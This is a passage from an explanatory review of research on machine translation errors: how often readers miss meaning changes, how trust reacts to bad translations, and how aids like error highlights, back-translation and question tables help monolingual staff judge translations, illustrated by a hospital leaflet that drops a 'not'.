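Part of their answer is machine translation literacy, an idea they take from *Machine Translation and Global Research*, a 2019 book for scholars by Lynne Bowker and Jairo Buitrago Ciro. A literate user knows roughly how the technology works, when it is useful and the possible consequences of relying on it. Professional translators ask their clients for a brief that explains what the text is for and who will read it. According to Carpuat and colleagues, other users may not realise that this information matters, and may think of translation as an exact science or as a job that any bilingual person can do.

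Some of what people need to learn is short enough to fit on a card. At the parliamentary meeting, CIOL's chief executive, John Worne, called for simple checklists and said that AI translation often gets proper names, numbers and negatives wrong. Someone who knew this would double-check a dose, or an instruction to stop taking a medicine, even in a text that read perfectly. Few workplaces teach this. Vieira surveyed 2,520 UK public service professionals for a report that CIOL published in 2024. A third had used machine translation at work, and 72 percent of all respondents said their workplace training had never mentioned it.

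Dorst, Salmi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Translation Literacy in the age of GenAI*, cite studies showing that all users, not only students of languages and translation, increasingly need such knowledge. A group within the European Language Council has written a guide for users and policy makers. According to ITI (2025), a British association of translators and interpreters, the guide argues neither for nor against generative AI, but explains how these systems differ from human communicators and what that implies for translation. Such teaching may reach people who are already uneasy about the translations they use. In the museum experiment by Xiao and colleagues, many of the visitors who relied on faulty translations did so because they had no way to judge them, not necessarily because they thought them correct.

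Knowing about typical errors helps only if people also know that a machine did the translating. Vieira holds that anyone who uses machine translation in a public service should say so and, as far as possible, get consent from the people it affects. If a doctor has to put a machine translation into a patient's record, Vieira recommends adding the original text and a note on how it was translated. A colleague who reads both languages could then find a mistake months later.

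The same would work for the leaflet. If the hospital printed the English beside the Spanish, a patient's bilingual daughter could notice the missing "not" and ring the ward. Carpuat and colleagues likewise want tools to make the original easy to open and compare, since many people use translation for languages they partly know. Unlike professional review or a software check before publication, publishing the source lets every bilingual reader act as a reviser, at almost no cost and for as long as the text is in use.

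### Access first

CIOL acknowledges that most of the world's content is never translated. Comparing AI with a careful professional is irrelevant for such text, because no professional would have translated it. The Linguist, CIOL's magazine, gives examples from British public services. Nurses used machine translation to direct patients around a hospital, a task nobody would book an interpreter for, and emergency call handlers used it to tell callers that an interpreter would soon be on the line.

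YouTube and Meta have both built their dubbing services on the premise that a small channel that could never pay a studio for one foreign-language version can now publish many. The channel's owner may reasonably feel that a flawed Portuguese dub serves Brazilian viewers better than none. An article on the website of AUSIT, the Australian institute for interpreters and translators, makes a similar point about live events that could never have afforded human interpreters at scale. Vieira and Al Sharou (2025), in *Everyday machine translation*, find that the technology, when it works, helps messages reach more people and makes public-sector websites more accessible, though it can also distort and mislead.

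The argument is strongest where people need information quickly in many languages. *Multilingual Communication in the Asylum Context* (Moerman, Tezcan and Macken, 2026) tested systems in 14 languages for centres that receive asylum seekers, with only 358 already translated sentences to guide the software. *Translating Under Pressure* (Castaldo, Staiano and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to translate disaster messages into very simple English, for occasions when a service cannot cover every language. A slightly faulty translation into someone's own language may be clearly better than elementary English, and a flood warning loses its value while it waits for a reviser.

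Vieira supports professional review of leaflets and consent forms but rejects two assumptions common among its supporters. The first is that paid human language services are always trustworthy. Professionals in Vieira's research described interpreters who did not turn up and others who mistranslated. The second is that avoiding machine translation is always safer. Boostlingo, an interpreting company, surveyed more than 370 people in the field for a 2026 report. Half of them knew of cases in which someone with limited English needed an interpreter and did not get one, according to tcworld's *AI is not replacing interpreters*.

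A little algebra makes the reasoning explicit. Let *B* be the good that a correct translation does compared with no translation, *H* the harm that a misleading one does, and *p* the chance that it misleads. Publishing it unchecked is better than publishing nothing if

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *H*, which is the same as *p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

A wrong direction to the X-ray department may waste about as much time as a correct one saves. *H* then equals *B*, and the translation is worth having if it is right more than half the time. If a wrong instruction in the tablet sentence does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the chance of error must be below 1 percent. But the formula only compares an unchecked translation with none. If the hospital could pay a reviser for half an hour, it could publish a checked translation instead, and the case for publishing unchecked text becomes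 much weaker.

Governments also have an interest in access, since they must reach residents in many languages on limited budgets. Vieira quotes a British technology minister who, in reply to a parliamentary question, said that most AI systems, including machine translation, are best regulated where people use them. That leaves the choice to each hospital or council. Vieira finds the reply sensible in many ways but asks who will help them choose.

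### How far the views are compatible

Few of the people cited here hold only one of these views. The American Translators Association wants expert review where the stakes are high, and in 2023 it also asked for openness about AI translations, with disclaimers about possible faults. CIOL considers a ban on AI in public services impractical and undesirable. Schumacher, in *Fostering MT Literacy and Reasserting the Value of Human Translators*, supports both machine translation literacy and professional translators. According to the article on AUSIT's website, researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston found that patients wanted AI interpreting for quick, routine exchanges and human interpreters when empathy and cultural knowledge matter.

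A single hospital could use all four approaches. A reviser would check the leaflet and the consent forms, since thousands of patients will depend on them. Software would check the long website and send doubtful passages to the same reviser. Every machine-translated page would carry a label and a link to the English, and nurses would use an app to give directions. Vieira suggests deciding by how stable a text is, how urgently people need it, how many will see or hear it and whether it could have legal force. The Linguist (2025) describes managing AI in a "risk-balanced way", a phrase all four camps could probably accept.

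They would still compete for money. CIOL wants public bodies to protect their budgets for professional translation and raise them where possible. Vieira feared that even a qualified defence of machine translation would give managers an excuse for cuts. A hospital that buys checking software to support its reviser may decide a year later that it no longer needs the reviser. The label on the website could likewise become a reason to publish pages that nobody has checked.

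Sorting texts by risk is also difficult. Vieira found that a routine exchange can easily turn into a medical one. For example, a nurse who uses an app to say good morning may hear in reply that the patient has stopped taking their tablets. On platforms, there may be no sorting at all. A video about gardening and one about insulin go through the same dubbing system with the same default settings.

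### The facts in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk a public body may take on a patient's behalf, but much of it depends on five questions that evidence can help answer.

- **What do audiences notice?** All four camps assume that people miss some errors, but the number matters. If readers could usually sense a wrong meaning, labels and teaching would do much of the work of a reviser. Even supporters of professional review describe audiences differently. The American Translators Association stresses that faulty translations look accurate, while Federici told the parliamentary meeting that patients can often recognise raw machine translation and feel disrespected by it. Both may be right, since a patient can notice clumsy wording and still miss a reversed instruction.

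- **What do professional post-editors catch?** The case for human review depends on revisers who really compare each sentence with its source. If a smooth translation lulls them as it lulls other readers, the hospital is paying for reassurance. Software that highlights likely errors might help, but Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, found that accurate highlights are not necessarily useful ones.

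- **What does software catch?** A program that finds 95 percent of errors but misses most lost negations would be a poor guard for a medical leaflet. Lavie and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, call accurate error detection a persistent challenge, and Carpuat and colleagues cite a study in which quality estimation helped doctors overall but failed to detect the most clinically severe errors.

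- **What do labels change?** A patient who sees "translated by AI" might ask a nurse about the tablets, ignore the label, or stop trusting a leaflet that is entirely correct. Carpuat and colleagues cite evidence that people judge identical translations differently depending on whether the label names a machine or a human. That shows an effect on opinion, but oversight needs labels that help people tell good translations from bad.

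- **How does the harm from bad translation compare with the harm from none?** The argument for access needs this comparison, and it is hard to make because the harm from missing translations leaves few traces. Hibbs told the parliamentary meeting about a bone marrow transplant patient who died partly because of misunderstood medication instructions, with a language barrier contributing. A supporter of professional review could cite that death, and so could someone who wants every ward to have a translation app. Which of them it supports depends on what help the patient could realistically have had at the time.

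## What audiences notice when they cannot read the source

The clearest measurement of how many accuracy errors readers miss comes from translations made in January 2020, before large language models did most machine translation. *Relations between comprehensibility and adequacy errors in machine translation output* (Popović, 2020) used 222 English film and product reviews that Google, Bing and Amazon had translated into Croatian and Serbian, 19,837 words in all. Native speakers first read only the translations, marking everything they could not understand and, as a lesser problem, anything they understood but found ungrammatical or awkward. About two weeks later, they reread the translations alongside the English and marked every change of meaning.

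The systems changed the meaning of 1,963 words. On the first reading, the annotators noticed no problem with 588 of these (30 percent) and found another 490 (25 percent) slightly odd but understandable. Only the remaining 885 made no sense to them. The table compares the two readings for the whole text, using Popović's counts.

| First reading, without the English | Meaning changed | Meaning intact | Share changed |
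|---|---|---|---|
| Could not understand it | 885 | 1,002 | 47% |
| Understood it, but found it odd | 490 | 2,183 | 18% |
| Saw no problem | 588 | about 14,700 | 4% |

Confusion was a poor guide to accuracy. More than half of the words that confused the annotators were correct or nearly correct. Often, an error elsewhere had made the whole sentence hard to follow. Someone who distrusted every odd word would have caught 70 percent of the changed words, but would also have doubted nearly a quarter of the text.

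One reviewer praised "the special effects with the mummy's ghost". The translation has "duhom mame", the ghost of somebody's mother. This is the wrong sense of "mummy", but the annotator accepted it because the grammar is right and a film could easily have such a ghost. Another wrong choice of sense turned "best readily available food coloring" into roughly "best easy coloring of food", which the annotator could not understand. Whether readers accepted such a mistake depended on whether the wrong meaning happened to make sense. Ambiguous words accounted for similar shares of the changed words that readers accepted (24 percent) and those they could not understand (27 percent).

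Omissions were much harder to notice. Popović reports that 71.5 percent of them were visible only with the English at hand, but that percentage is based on a total that includes places where readers suspected an omission and nothing was missing. Excluding these false alarms raises the share of omissions that readers missed to about 88 percent. When readers suspected an omission, they were right only a third of the time.

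An ordinary audience would probably do worse than Popović's annotators, who were researchers and students of computational linguistics told to look for faults. The annotators also knew English, so they could sometimes guess the original wording behind a strange phrase, and Popović suggests using readers who don't know English in future studies. On the other hand, the reviews contained spelling mistakes that confused the systems, and Croatian and Serbian have complicated grammar and less training text than the largest languages. The exact percentages may not apply to a Spanish leaflet translated by a current model.

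### Trust after a bad translation

Readers who accept a wrong translation might still learn to be careful once they find out it was wrong. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, tested this in a survey with 89 usable responses from American adults. Participants read five machine translations of news passages. After each one, they rated their trust in the system, then saw a human translation and could revise their rating. The machine translations were the same for everyone except the fourth, which was good for some participants, garbled for others and misleading for the rest.

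The garbled translation lowered average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, though trust recovered as soon as the next good translation appeared. The misleading translation lowered it by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change among people who saw another good translation. A comprehension question had confirmed that participants who saw the misleading translation took in the false meaning. After they read the correct version, their average trust in the misleading passage itself hardly changed, from 3.00 to 3.11.

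Martindale and Carpuat did not check whether participants understood the human translation, so some may not have noticed that the two versions disagreed. This is weak evidence, since the study used only one misleading passage and only 28 people saw it. But if people can overlook a contradiction when the correct translation is on the screen, a patient who never sees the correct translation has little chance of learning which translations to distrust.

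### The museum experiment

In the museum experiment by Xiao and colleagues, participants did find out when a translation had misled them. The 452 visitors to Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C., helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find a lost item. They saw four Spanish messages describing places in the museum, each with an English translation. For each message, they rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two pictures matched the message, and said how confident they were. They then learned whether they had chosen the right picture.

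The first and last translations were correct. The middle two contained errors, and the researchers randomly assigned each visitor one type. Some visitors got visible errors in the English, such as "the children's bros" for "the children's books". Others got accuracy errors, such as translating the Spanish "Había varias pantallas chicas" as "There were several girls in glasses." The sentence means "There were several small screens", but "chicas" can also mean "girls". This mistake still pointed some of these visitors to the right picture, while for others the wrong picture showed a girl in glasses.

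The 36 visitors with good Spanish detected all error types. The 353 with some Spanish detected the visible errors but not the accuracy errors. The 63 with no Spanish did not rate any type of faulty translation significantly lower than correct ones, even when the English contained a nonsense word.

That last result is strange, because English speakers with no Spanish had detected the visible errors when the researchers tested their material. The visitors may have thought they were being asked whether the English matched the Spanish, and felt unable to say. The experiment also had only about 21 people without Spanish for each type of error, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The result therefore doesn't show that people who don't know the source language cannot recognise bad English.

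The result for people with some Spanish comes from a much larger group and matters more for oversight. These visitors saw a short Spanish sentence directly above its translation and still missed the accuracy errors. If the hospital printed its English text beside the Spanish, as the previous section suggested, a relative with a little English might read both versions and still miss such errors. The relative would probably need to know both languages well to catch them.

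Misleading translations led visitors with little or no Spanish to choose the wrong picture more often, but the type of error had no significant effect on how confident visitors were in their choice. Many relied on the English because they had no way to judge it. Visitors who answered wrongly because of a mistranslation were more likely to say they had compared the English with the Spanish, but comparing did not help people who could not read Spanish.

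Finding out about the errors made visitors slightly more cautious. On a five-point scale, willingness to use the system again averaged 3.00 among those who had seen accuracy errors that made no difference to their choice, 2.90 among those whose choice was affected, and 2.81 among those who had seen the visible errors. These differences are small, and little was at stake in the game. Xiao and colleagues also note that museum visitors who volunteer for a study may read more carefully than most people.

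### Learning where a system fails

Long experience with one system might teach people where it tends to go wrong. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 45 people, of whom 13 had basic French, 18 intermediate and 14 fluent. Each worked through 16 short passages, listening to French sentences and reading a machine translation into English. They could accept a sentence or give up points to replace it with a professional translation. A question-answering program then used the final English text to answer a multiple-choice question. The participant gained points if the program answered correctly and lost six if it did not.

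Across all participants, the share of correct answers rose by about 1.5 percentage points with each passage. It rose by 1.8 points for people with intermediate French, 1.6 for fluent speakers and 0.9 for those with basic French. But the basic group's average reward did not improve. They were replacing more sentences to be safe, without getting better at finding the wrong ones. Fluent speakers finished with an average score of 57.0, compared with 40.5 for the intermediate group and 38.5 for the basic group.

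Participants most easily learned to recognise incomplete or unnatural translations, and errors caused by noisy speech or similar-sounding words. When they described what they had learned to look for, they most often mentioned unnaturally literal wording. A mistranslation in natural English would not have given them this clue, and people who have learned to associate errors with clumsy wording may trust a smooth translation more than before.

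Errors linked to a passage's topic were the hardest to anticipate. The speech system did worse on sport than on science, but participants made little use of this. Newer systems' errors are also hard to predict from a text's topic. Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, used software to search about 3,000 topics for texts that Google Translate, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 translated badly. They suggest that a model may handle Baroque music theory well but can fail on a mundane subject such as concrete masonry. The hardest topic they found was the difference between prison and jail. German, one of their target languages, normally uses "Gefängnis" for both, so a translation can easily lose the distinction without looking wrong.

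Han and colleagues gave extra help to some participants, in groups of only 15. A transcript of the French raised accuracy from 64.6 to 68.0 percent and the average score from 46.9 to 49.8. Highlighting suspected errors raised accuracy to 70.0 percent but lowered the score to 38.5, because people paid to replace too many of the marked sentences.

The conditions for learning were unusually good because 11 of the 16 passages contained an error that changed the program's answer, and the game attached points to every decision. Someone who reads mostly correct translations sees few errors to learn from and rarely finds out about the ones they have accepted.

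### Professionals and experts without the source

Some studies suggest that readers need the source much less than this. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Picinini and Castilho (2025) asked four professional translators at eBay to assess travel reviews and customer help pages that Microsoft's and DeepL's systems had translated from English into Brazilian Portuguese. The translators saw whole documents, first in Portuguese only and a week later alongside the English.

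The translators' ratings barely changed when they could see the English source. In a test of Microsoft's system alone, they gave it an average of 3.7 out of 5 without the English and 3.8 with it. When they compared the two systems, DeepL scored 4.7 without the English and 4.6 with it, while Microsoft scored 3.8 both times. They rated the time required at 3.75 out of 10 without the English and 6.5 with it, so a company that only wants to know which system is better could apparently save time by leaving out the source.

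Translators can find different errors with and without the source even when the averages are similar. In the test of Microsoft's system alone, they marked an average of 24 errors without the source and 29 with it. But one translator's count rose from 6 to 17, and another's count of major errors fell from 26 to 15. Some problems were visible only with the English, and others apparently turned out to be less serious than they had looked.

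Picinini and Castilho also sorted the reported errors and concluded that 325 of 333, or 98 percent, were detectable from the Portuguese alone. This figure measures something different from Popović's finding that readers accepted 30 percent of the words with a changed meaning. Popović counted only changes of meaning and checked whether readers had noticed them, while Picinini and Castilho included grammar and style and decided afterwards which errors a reader could have found. Unlike a normal audience, their translators also knew English and the usual mistakes in machine translation from it.

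Six of the eight errors judged undetectable were major. In one, the system translated a "steep" mountain ridge as an "incredible" one. In another, it left out the sentence "You need an eBay account to bid on an auction item." The sentence before it explained when customers could buy without an account, so the remaining text was correct and had no obvious gap, but a customer could have wrongly concluded that guests could bid in auctions.

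Knowing the subject can partly make up for not knowing the language. Schwartz (2014), in *Monolingual Post-Editing by a Domain Expert is Highly Effective for Translation Triage*, gave machine translations of a French scientific article to an English speaker who knew the field but not French. For each of the article's 241 segments, mostly sentences, the expert saw the output of three systems, wrote a corrected version and recorded how confident they were in it. The expert was confident in 209 of the corrected versions, and a bilingual judge found 202 of those, or about 97 percent, completely correct.

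Of the seven others, four had minor faults and two contained phrases that were also bad English. The last read perfectly but omitted a clause of the French, and the expert had not noticed. In an earlier experiment that Schwartz reanalysed, eight people who knew no Russian corrected machine translations of news into English. They got far fewer sentences right, 57 percent in texts originally written in Russian and 71 percent in texts originally written in English.

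Schwartz tested only one expert on one article, and did not measure how many of the machine translations were correct to begin with. Having three versions must also have helped, because a word or clause missing from one could appear in another. Even people who know both languages seem to benefit from such comparisons. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), annotators who marked two Chinese-to-English translations side by side found many accuracy errors that went unmarked when annotators judged one translation at a time. The hospital's patients have only one version of the leaflet, so they cannot make this comparison.

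### What context and expertise can reveal

Context helps readers notice errors that make a text inconsistent. In the experiment by Picinini and Castilho, one system used three Portuguese words for the Great Wall of China: one for a defensive wall, one for a garden wall and one for the wall of a room. Readers might not have noticed the error in a single sentence about "the wall", but a reader of the whole review could see that something was wrong. In another review, a masculine pronoun referred to Notre Dame, although the Portuguese word for cathedral is feminine.

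Expertise helps when a wrong translation contradicts something the reader already knows. Someone who had seen the film in Popović's example would know that it had a mummy in it, and a pharmacist would probably question a leaflet that told patients to stop taking antibiotics once they felt better. Patients read the leaflet because they do not already know this, so readers are worst at checking the information they most need. The same instruction could be good advice for a painkiller, so even the pharmacist has to know which drug the leaflet is about.

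Neither kind of knowledge helps much when the right and wrong meanings are equally likely. A pharmacist may know a drug's usual dose range but not whether the doctor wrote 20 or 40 milligrams, if both are normal. Even a careful reader will not notice that a paragraph about side effects is missing if the rest of the leaflet makes sense without it.

A translation can also sound more certain than its source. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) give the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected," which does not say whose proposal it was. A translator may have to choose, or may choose unnecessarily, and someone who reads "Mohan's proposal" cannot tell that the original was ambiguous. Gain and colleagues therefore argue that no one can judge accuracy without the source, even with a good human translation for comparison, because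 that translator may also have guessed.

Viewers of a dub have the picture for context, but they cannot go back over a sentence as easily as readers can. To compare a word with one used two minutes earlier, they have to remember the earlier word or rewind.

### Whether better models make errors harder to see

Better models make fewer errors, but the errors that remain may be harder to see. Suppose an older system gets the meaning of 100 words in every 1,000 wrong and readers accept 30 of them, which is close to Popović's figures. Suppose also, using invented figures, that a newer system gets 25 wrong and readers accept 20. Readers are better off because they accept a third fewer errors. But the number of errors they notice has fallen from 70 to 5, so they will probably think the system has improved far more than it has.

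When neural networks replaced the statistical systems of the early 2010s, readers could no longer rely on broken grammar to warn them of a bad translation. Popović cites a 2019 study which found that the neural systems also produced more misleading translations than the older ones.

There is also a theoretical reason why accuracy and natural wording can conflict. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) defines a system's naturalness, *N*, by how closely its output as a whole resembles text originally written in the target language. *A*(*N*) is the highest average accuracy possible for a system at least that natural. Fewer systems meet a stricter naturalness requirement, and the best of them cannot be more accurate than the best of the larger set, so *A*(*N*) can only stay level or fall as *N* rises. Flamich and colleagues argue that in practice it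 almost always falls at some point, because perfectly accurate translations would hardly ever have the same mix of words and phrases as original writing.

Their example is the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett." "My teacher is nice" is natural English but omits that the teacher is a woman. "My female teacher is nice" keeps that detail but sounds odd. Most English readers would prefer the first version, and they could not tell from it that a detail was missing.

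This limit applies only to systems that are already close to the best possible. A weaker system can become both more accurate and more natural, as translation systems have over the past decade. The proof therefore doesn't show that today's models mislead people more often than older ones. It does suggest that continuing to train a very good model to sound natural may eventually make its translations less accurate, and that an audience would welcome the change.

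Studies show that recent models translating difficult texts still make errors that leave the sentence readable. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examines leading models' translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. The most important errors were omissions, wrong doctrinal terms, additions, confusion over who did what, and lost or reversed negation. Pali is an extreme case because models have far less of it to learn from than Spanish. Such errors are presumably much rarer in a hospital leaflet, though the mistake with the tablets was also a lost negation.

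As with dubs, a good translation of one text may be weak evidence that the next will be good. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, the same three models translated two works by the Greek physician Galen. They made 170 errors in one, about 5 of them critical (2.9 percent), and 265 in the other, about 57 of them critical (21.5 percent).

Nobody appears to have repeated Popović's experiment on a system from 2025 or 2026. The closest experiment, by Picinini and Castilho, used translations from February 2024 and only four readers, all professionals who knew the source language. A proper repeat would need readers who do not know it, and far more text. If a current model changes the meaning of one word in 1,000, a sample the size of Popović's would contain about 20 such errors, too few to learn much about which ones readers miss. Collecting as many errors as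 Popović did would take about two million translated words, and bilingual annotators would have to compare them all with the source.

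## Aids for people who must judge a translation they cannot check

The hospital's staff must decide whether to hand out a Spanish leaflet that none of them can read. Software can help by presenting the comparison between the original and the translation in a form they can read, and researchers have tested four main ways of doing this.

### Four aids applied to the tablet sentence

The staff have the English line "Do not stop taking the tablets if you feel better" and a faulty Spanish translation, "Deje de tomar los comprimidos si se siente mejor", which means "Stop taking the tablets if you feel better".

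Error highlights come from quality estimation software trained on examples of marked errors. The software compares the source sentence with its translation and colours the suspect Spanish words by severity. It might colour "Deje de tomar" red, for a critical error. The staff would then know where the problem was, but not what it was. Omissions are also awkward to highlight, because the software cannot colour a missing word such as the "No" in this example.

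A language model can write an explanation that assesses the translation in a few English sentences. A good explanation would point out that the Spanish leaves out the negation, but a bad one might praise the translation or object to a harmless word choice. The staff could not tell whether the explanation they had was good or bad.

People who cannot read a translation can have it translated back into their own language. They might then compare a sentence such as "Stop taking the tablets if you feel better" with their original, but they have to spot any difference themselves and decide whether it matters.

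The fourth aid is a table of questions and answers. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, describe how to build one. A language model lists the simple facts in the English sentence, and another program discards any that contradict it. A model then writes questions about the sentence and answers each one twice, first from the original and then from the back-translation. For the tablet sentence, the result might look like this:

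| Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| What should you do if you feel better? | Do not stop taking the tablets | Stop taking the tablets |
| What are you taking? | Tablets | Tablets |

AskQE can also condense the table into a score, which is less useful here. One version measures how many words the two answers share. In the first row, all four words of the shorter answer appear in the longer one, which has six, so the overlap is

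F1 = 2 × (4/4) × (4/6) / (4/4 + 4/6) = 0.8.

The second row scores 1, and the average is 0.9. In tests with planted errors, harmless misspellings averaged about 0.82 and changes of meaning about 0.50, so this score would make the reversed instruction look safer than a typical misspelling. A person reading the table would see the problem at once. The score would fall if the model happened to generate the question "Should you stop taking the tablets if you feel better?", because "no" and "yes" have no words in common.

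Ki and colleagues also simulated decisions to accept or reject medical translations based on this score. The decisions matched those implied by professional annotators' marks in 75.75 percent of cases, versus 68.85 percent for a score that compared the source and the back-translation directly. But the average score was 0.736 for translations with nothing worse than a neutral remark and 0.688 for those with a critical error. Because this gap is so small, a reader can infer little about any single sentence from its score.

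### Deciding whether to share a translation

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested all four aids with 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish, and analysed the answers of 72, 18 for each aid. Participants imagined wanting to pass on official COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. They saw 20 English sentences with Spanish translations, many containing planted errors. Five bilingual annotators judged, by vote, that ten translations were safe to share and ten needed a bilingual review first. Participants decided about each sentence without help, then saw their assigned aid and decided again.

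| Aid | Correct before the aid | Correct with the aid | Good translations recognised with the aid | Bad translations recognised with the aid | Decisions changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 54.6% | 10.0% |
| Explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 62.2% | 7.2% |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 68.7% | 7.8% |

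Without help, participants recognised 73.3 percent of the good translations but only 50.9 percent of the bad ones, about the same as guessing. Every aid except highlights significantly improved overall accuracy.

The group with question tables had the highest accuracy at the end of the experiment, but also at the start. It gained 10.6 percentage points, while the back-translation group gained 11.3, and the final difference between the two groups was not significant. The experiment doesn't show that question tables are worth the extra trouble over back-translation, which anyone can get from a translation app.

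Explanations led people to abandon correct decisions more often than any other aid did. In 8.6 percent of all decisions, people became unwilling to share a good translation, and in 4.7 percent they accepted a bad one they had first rejected. But in 12.5 percent of decisions, explanations led people to reject a bad translation they had first accepted, also the highest rate of any aid. A hospital that would rather pay for an unnecessary review than publish a dangerous sentence might therefore find explanations about as useful as question tables. Llama 3, a model from 2024, wrote the explanations, and a current model would probably write better ones.

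Participants found highlights the most tiring aid and the least helpful. One called them useless because they didn't show what the marked words meant.

Even with question tables, participants would have shared almost a third of the bad translations. Half of the translations in the experiment were bad, far more than a hospital should expect. Suppose 20 of its 1,000 sentences are bad, and its staff do as well as the participants with question tables. They would send about 14 of the bad sentences and about 149 good ones to a bilingual reviewer, and publish the other 6 bad ones. That is much less work than reviewing everything, but it would not make the leaflets safe.

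### Confidence and dangerous errors

Back-translation did less well in an earlier experiment. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, asked 52 English speakers to write messages for online forms, such as a special request to a hotel. Software translated the messages into Czech or Estonian, and the writers could reword their English until they were satisfied. They saw a back-translation for only some of the messages. Over 2,486 completed messages, back-translation raised the writers' confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but native speakers' ratings of the translations did not change significantly.

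Rewording the English sometimes improved the translation. The Czech translation of "I teach my son English" meant teaching "my son, an Englishman", and one writer fixed this by adding the word "language". But when another writer changed "has expired" to "is out of date", the Czech meant that an identity card had become obsolete.

Zouhar and colleagues also compared earlier complete versions of the messages with the final ones. When back-translation was the writers' only aid, the translation came to match their own English better, by 0.33 points on a five-point scale. But their English moved 0.24 points away from the message they were meant to convey, so the translation matched that message only 0.10 points better, which was not significant. Hospital staff who simplify a sentence until the back-translation looks right could likewise lose a condition or an exception.

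The extra confidence may have been justified, since the translations averaged 4.19 out of 5 for overall quality. But writers' confidence correlated only weakly with translation quality (0.14), so it was almost no evidence that a given translation was good.

The study of doctors mentioned earlier is the closest test of the hospital's problem. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) recruited 65 English-speaking doctors who knew no Chinese. They took 28 sentences from real emergency department discharge instructions, deliberately including many that were hard to translate, and translated them into Chinese with Google Translate. The doctors decided whether to give each translation to a patient, first without help and then with an aid. Thirty doctors saw a quality estimate, worded as one of three statements about how much of the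 meaning the translation kept. The other 35 saw a back-translation.

Mehandru and colleagues took confidence into account when scoring the decisions, so a confident mistake lowered the score more than a hesitant one. The average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality estimates, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation, which was not a significant change.

The result was different for the dangerous translations. Of the doctors with a back-translation, 94 percent rejected a faulty translation of instructions for taking two antibiotics, compared with 53 percent of those with a quality estimate. For a sentence about surgeons draining a patient's knee, the figures were 91 and 37 percent. The quality-estimation software had rated two of the nine riskiest translations as fully consistent with the English, so doctors who trusted it had no warning. But even with a back-translation, only 31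 percent of doctors rejected a faulty translation of advice to avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin.

Doctors with quality estimates did better on the good translations than doctors with back-translation. Back-translation may therefore have worked partly by making doctors more suspicious of every translation, since awkward English gives them a reason to reject even correct Chinese. That suspicion may be appropriate for discharge instructions if the hospital then calls a translator, but it is harder to defend if the patient goes home with nothing in writing.

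### How back-translation hides errors and invents them

A back-translation contains the second system's errors as well as the first's. Suppose the hospital's Spanish translation correctly begins "No deje de tomar los comprimidos" ("Do not stop taking the tablets"). "Tomar" can also mean "drink", so a poor second translation might be "Do not stop drinking the tablets". The staff would blame the Spanish and pay for a review they did not need.

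A hidden error is worse, because it gives staff false reassurance. Sometimes the error is in a distinction that English lacks. Both "estoy cansado" and "estoy cansada" come back as "I'm tired", so nobody can see that a woman is speaking in the masculine. Literal translations of idioms can also turn back into the original idiom. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, repeats an early example in which a bad translation of "tit for tat" came back perfect. Because language models favour likely wording, the second system may also correct the first one's error. "Do not stop taking the tablets" is a familiar line in leaflets, so a model could restore a "not" that the first system dropped.

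Researchers disagree about how often back-translation masks errors. When Ki and colleagues designed AskQE, they assumed that a good system would seldom mask an error and would at worst add new ones. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) partly supports this assumption, reporting that current language models largely avoided the classic failures in a test of 480 difficult samples.

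Oksanen measured the masking directly by planting 5,332 errors in translations of farm machinery manuals in 24 languages and having a small language model translate the passages back into English. Excluding errors that removed a condition, such as "after cleaning", 87 percent were still visible in the English. Oksanen then trained the model on other manuals from the same manufacturer, and the figure fell to 67 percent. For lost negations it fell from 85 to 66 percent, and for a "must" weakened to "should" or "may" it fell from 94 to 30 percent. The model had learned the usual content of such manuals and produced that instead of translating the errors.

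Standard quality scores rose with this training, so a company that chose its back-translator by those scores would have picked the one that hid more errors. Oksanen used rules rather than human readers to decide whether an error was visible, and a reader would probably have missed some of the errors counted as visible. Larger models may be more faithful than the one Oksanen used, but a hospital should still be wary of a back-translator trained on its own leaflets. Asking a chatbot to translate the Spanish back in the same conversation is probably unwise too, because the model can still draw on the original English.

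### Readers who know only the translation

All these experiments on sharing and sending translations tested people who, like the publisher, understood the source. The patient reads only Spanish and so cannot use an English back-translation, a limitation Ki and colleagues acknowledge. For such readers, they suggest keeping the highlights on the translation, writing explanations in the reader's language and rebuilding the question table. Software would translate the English leaflet into Spanish a second time, write Spanish questions about the new version and answer them from each version. The answers about the tablet sentence would conflict unless both translations had lost the "not".

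If the leaflet included the English original, patients who can't read English could paste it into a second translation app and compare the two Spanish versions. Printing the English may therefore help more people than the museum experiment by Xiao and colleagues suggests.

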